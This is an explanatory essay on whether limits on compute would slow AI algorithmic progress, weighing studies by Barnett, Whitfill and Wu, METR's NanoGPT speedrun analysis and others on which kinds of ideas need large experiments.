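Nine of the innovations, or 25%, took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check the result. Many still needed a lot of chips, because their purpose is to coordinate large numbers of chips.

For the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Both grew faster than the compute a dollar buys, so researchers were spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100 chips. But training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so experiments have become smaller relative to the models they are meant to improve.

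Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations if the experiments for each had used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half if they had used no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

In Barnett's full list, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and most of those 18 are older ideas. None of the eight innovations from 2024 took that little, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. This could mean that ideas that need little compute are running out, or that researchers with more compute run bigger experiments than they need to. Barnett considers the second explanation likely enough to say that the limits would exclude fewer ideas than the count suggests.

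The figures also leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each idea built on, and later tests in larger models. They therefore understate how much compute the researchers used, but they don't show the minimum a discovery requires.

### Replacing experiments with better thinking

If compute for experiments is scarce, researchers can think harder about which experiments to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research however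 many researchers there are.

The estimates use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline version, the inputs to research are labour and raw compute, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58. If raw compute is replaced with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

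The same history can produce both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation halves, the largest training runs grow tenfold, and a company responds by giving each researcher ten times as much compute. If compute is measured in operations, its use rose tenfold when its price halved, so the elasticity is ln 10/ln 2, or 3.3. But an experiment the size of the largest training run now costs five times as much, and each researcher still runs the same number of them, so the elasticity is zero when compute is measured in these experiments.

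The disagreement is therefore about how to measure what researchers need. Raw compute is the better measure if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, but the number of large experiments is better if an idea has to be tested near full size.

Neither estimate is solid:

| Version of the data | Raw compute | Full-size experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
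| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

With different compute prices, even the baseline estimate of 2.58 falls below 1. In an online discussion, Whitfill later accepted a related criticism that better algorithms also let researchers do more with the same compute, so the effective price of research compute fell faster than the baseline assumes. That would probably make 2.58 too high.

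The other version has a more basic problem because it applies one ratio of research compute to training compute to every company and year. That ratio, 1 to 3, was OpenAI's in 2024 and was the only one Whitfill and Wu had. Using it throughout assumes that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

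### Finding ideas at a fixed scale

The NanoGPT speedrun contest shows how research goes when experiments continue to need little compute. A record run now takes less than two minutes on the contest's eight H100 chips. In July 2026, METR published estimates of how much human work the records had taken.

Two leading contributors told METR that they spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it, and raised these estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on 16 hours for each further 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, halving the training time would cost about $170,000 in labour.

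The research effort needed for each further 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation for research, this effort rises in proportion to A^b, where A is efficiency, when experiments don't grow. Since A doubled and the effort hardly changed, b must have been close to zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find. The contributors said that the remaining ideas were thinning out, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

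METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range. The estimated hours are also rough, and the AI model's estimates correlated only weakly with the contributors' own. Before January 2025, each 1% had cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly borrowing other researchers' techniques. An original change took about eight times as many hours per 1% as a borrowed one. The flat cost therefore applies only to the later period, when the easy borrowing was over and contestants were inventing their own changes.

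The two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR's tests of AI agents suggest the same. METR gave each agent 32 H100s and up to $10,000, most of which went on experiments. The best two models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training only about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. However, METR thinks its setup used compute inefficiently, and developers have since released stronger models.

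Ideas from the speedrun can also work elsewhere. Contestants invented the Muon optimizer there, and developers have since adopted it widely. But the contest only rewards changes that help a model with 124 million parameters. An idea that helps only large models would look like a failure, so the speedrun can't show how many such ideas exist.

### Ideas that have to wait

Forethought describes a world in which growing compute keeps opening up new pools of ideas. An idea in one of these pools might give a gain of 3 if found today but 100 if found later, when training runs are larger. Finding it early would bring forward only the gain of 3.

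The Chinchilla scaling law mattered little until training runs became large. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts its gain over the earlier rule at a factor of 1.01 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰ and 3.4 at 10²². A researcher working at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have gained almost nothing from the discovery and could hardly have noticed the mistake in the earlier rule. The experiments that revealed the mistake took nearly a fifth as much compute as training Chinchilla. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter.

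Reinforcement learning for reasoning had to wait for a different reason. The training can only help a model that already succeeds sometimes. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten tries has an 81% chance. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this training began to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training and RLHF would probably have been wasted on models like GPT-2, even if someone had thought of them then.

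Small experiments can also mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might do harm at small scale but help at large scale. They conclude that limits on compute would make improvements harder to discover and to benefit from.

More compute also makes these ideas easier for everyone else to find. Forethought imagines a world that still hadn't discovered the transformer in 2026. A well-built transformer might by then be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a very badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so researchers could hardly miss it. Someone who discovers such an idea early gains little from it at first, and rivals are likely to find it around the time it becomes valuable.

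### Ideas that can pay at once

Better data is the clearest example of an idea that can help immediately. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from newer datasets with only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer with the better filtering methods could have benefited without waiting for larger training runs. They also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that it looks like automated researchers could find much of this progress by trying different datasets and measuring the results.

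These gains may not last as compute grows. Patel and Han note that most of their datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and that sorting a fixed stock of text can yield only limited gains. Companies also train their largest models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes discarding text a greater loss.

Some changes to the model itself also help immediately, even with very little compute. Sanderson and colleagues argue that more discoveries like layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention could keep AI advancing under hardware restrictions. Barnett's list shows that researchers found rotary encoding and FlashAttention with fairly small experiments. But each of the three has a measured gain of less than twofold, so an early discovery would bring a quick but modest benefit.

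Post-training can bring much larger gains without a new pre-training run. A single post-training innovation usually brings a 5- to 30-fold gain, according to Ho's summary of the research for Epoch AI. According to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base model, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone. But OpenAI was also using more and more compute for reinforcement learning, so this isn't an example of better ideas improving models while compute stayed fixed.

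How much an early discovery brings therefore depends on the kind of idea:

| Kind of idea | Can small experiments reveal it? | Does it pay before compute grows? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A design that scales better, such as the transformer | Yes, if it already helps at small scale | Partly, and more as compute grows |
| A rule for large budgets, such as the Chinchilla law | Hardly | Almost not at all |
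| A way to coordinate many chips, such as ZeRO | Partly, but testing it takes many chips | No |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Only if the model sometimes succeeds | No, until models are good enough, and then quickly |
| Better selection of training text | Yes | Yes, though the gain may shrink in larger models |
| A small, scale-independent change, such as rotary encoding | Yes | Yes, but usually less than twofold |

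This variety helps explain why Barnett expects limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress only slightly, while Gundlach and colleagues think they could slow it substantially. Barnett counts ideas, many of which needed only small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues weight ideas by how much compute they save, and attribute 88% of the gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two ideas whose benefits grew with compute. The transformer is consistent with both views. Its inventors found it using one eight-processor machine, but most of its estimated gain came from the much larger training runs that followed. Neither study covers post-training, which has driven much of the progress since 2024, and researchers have no comparable measurements for it.
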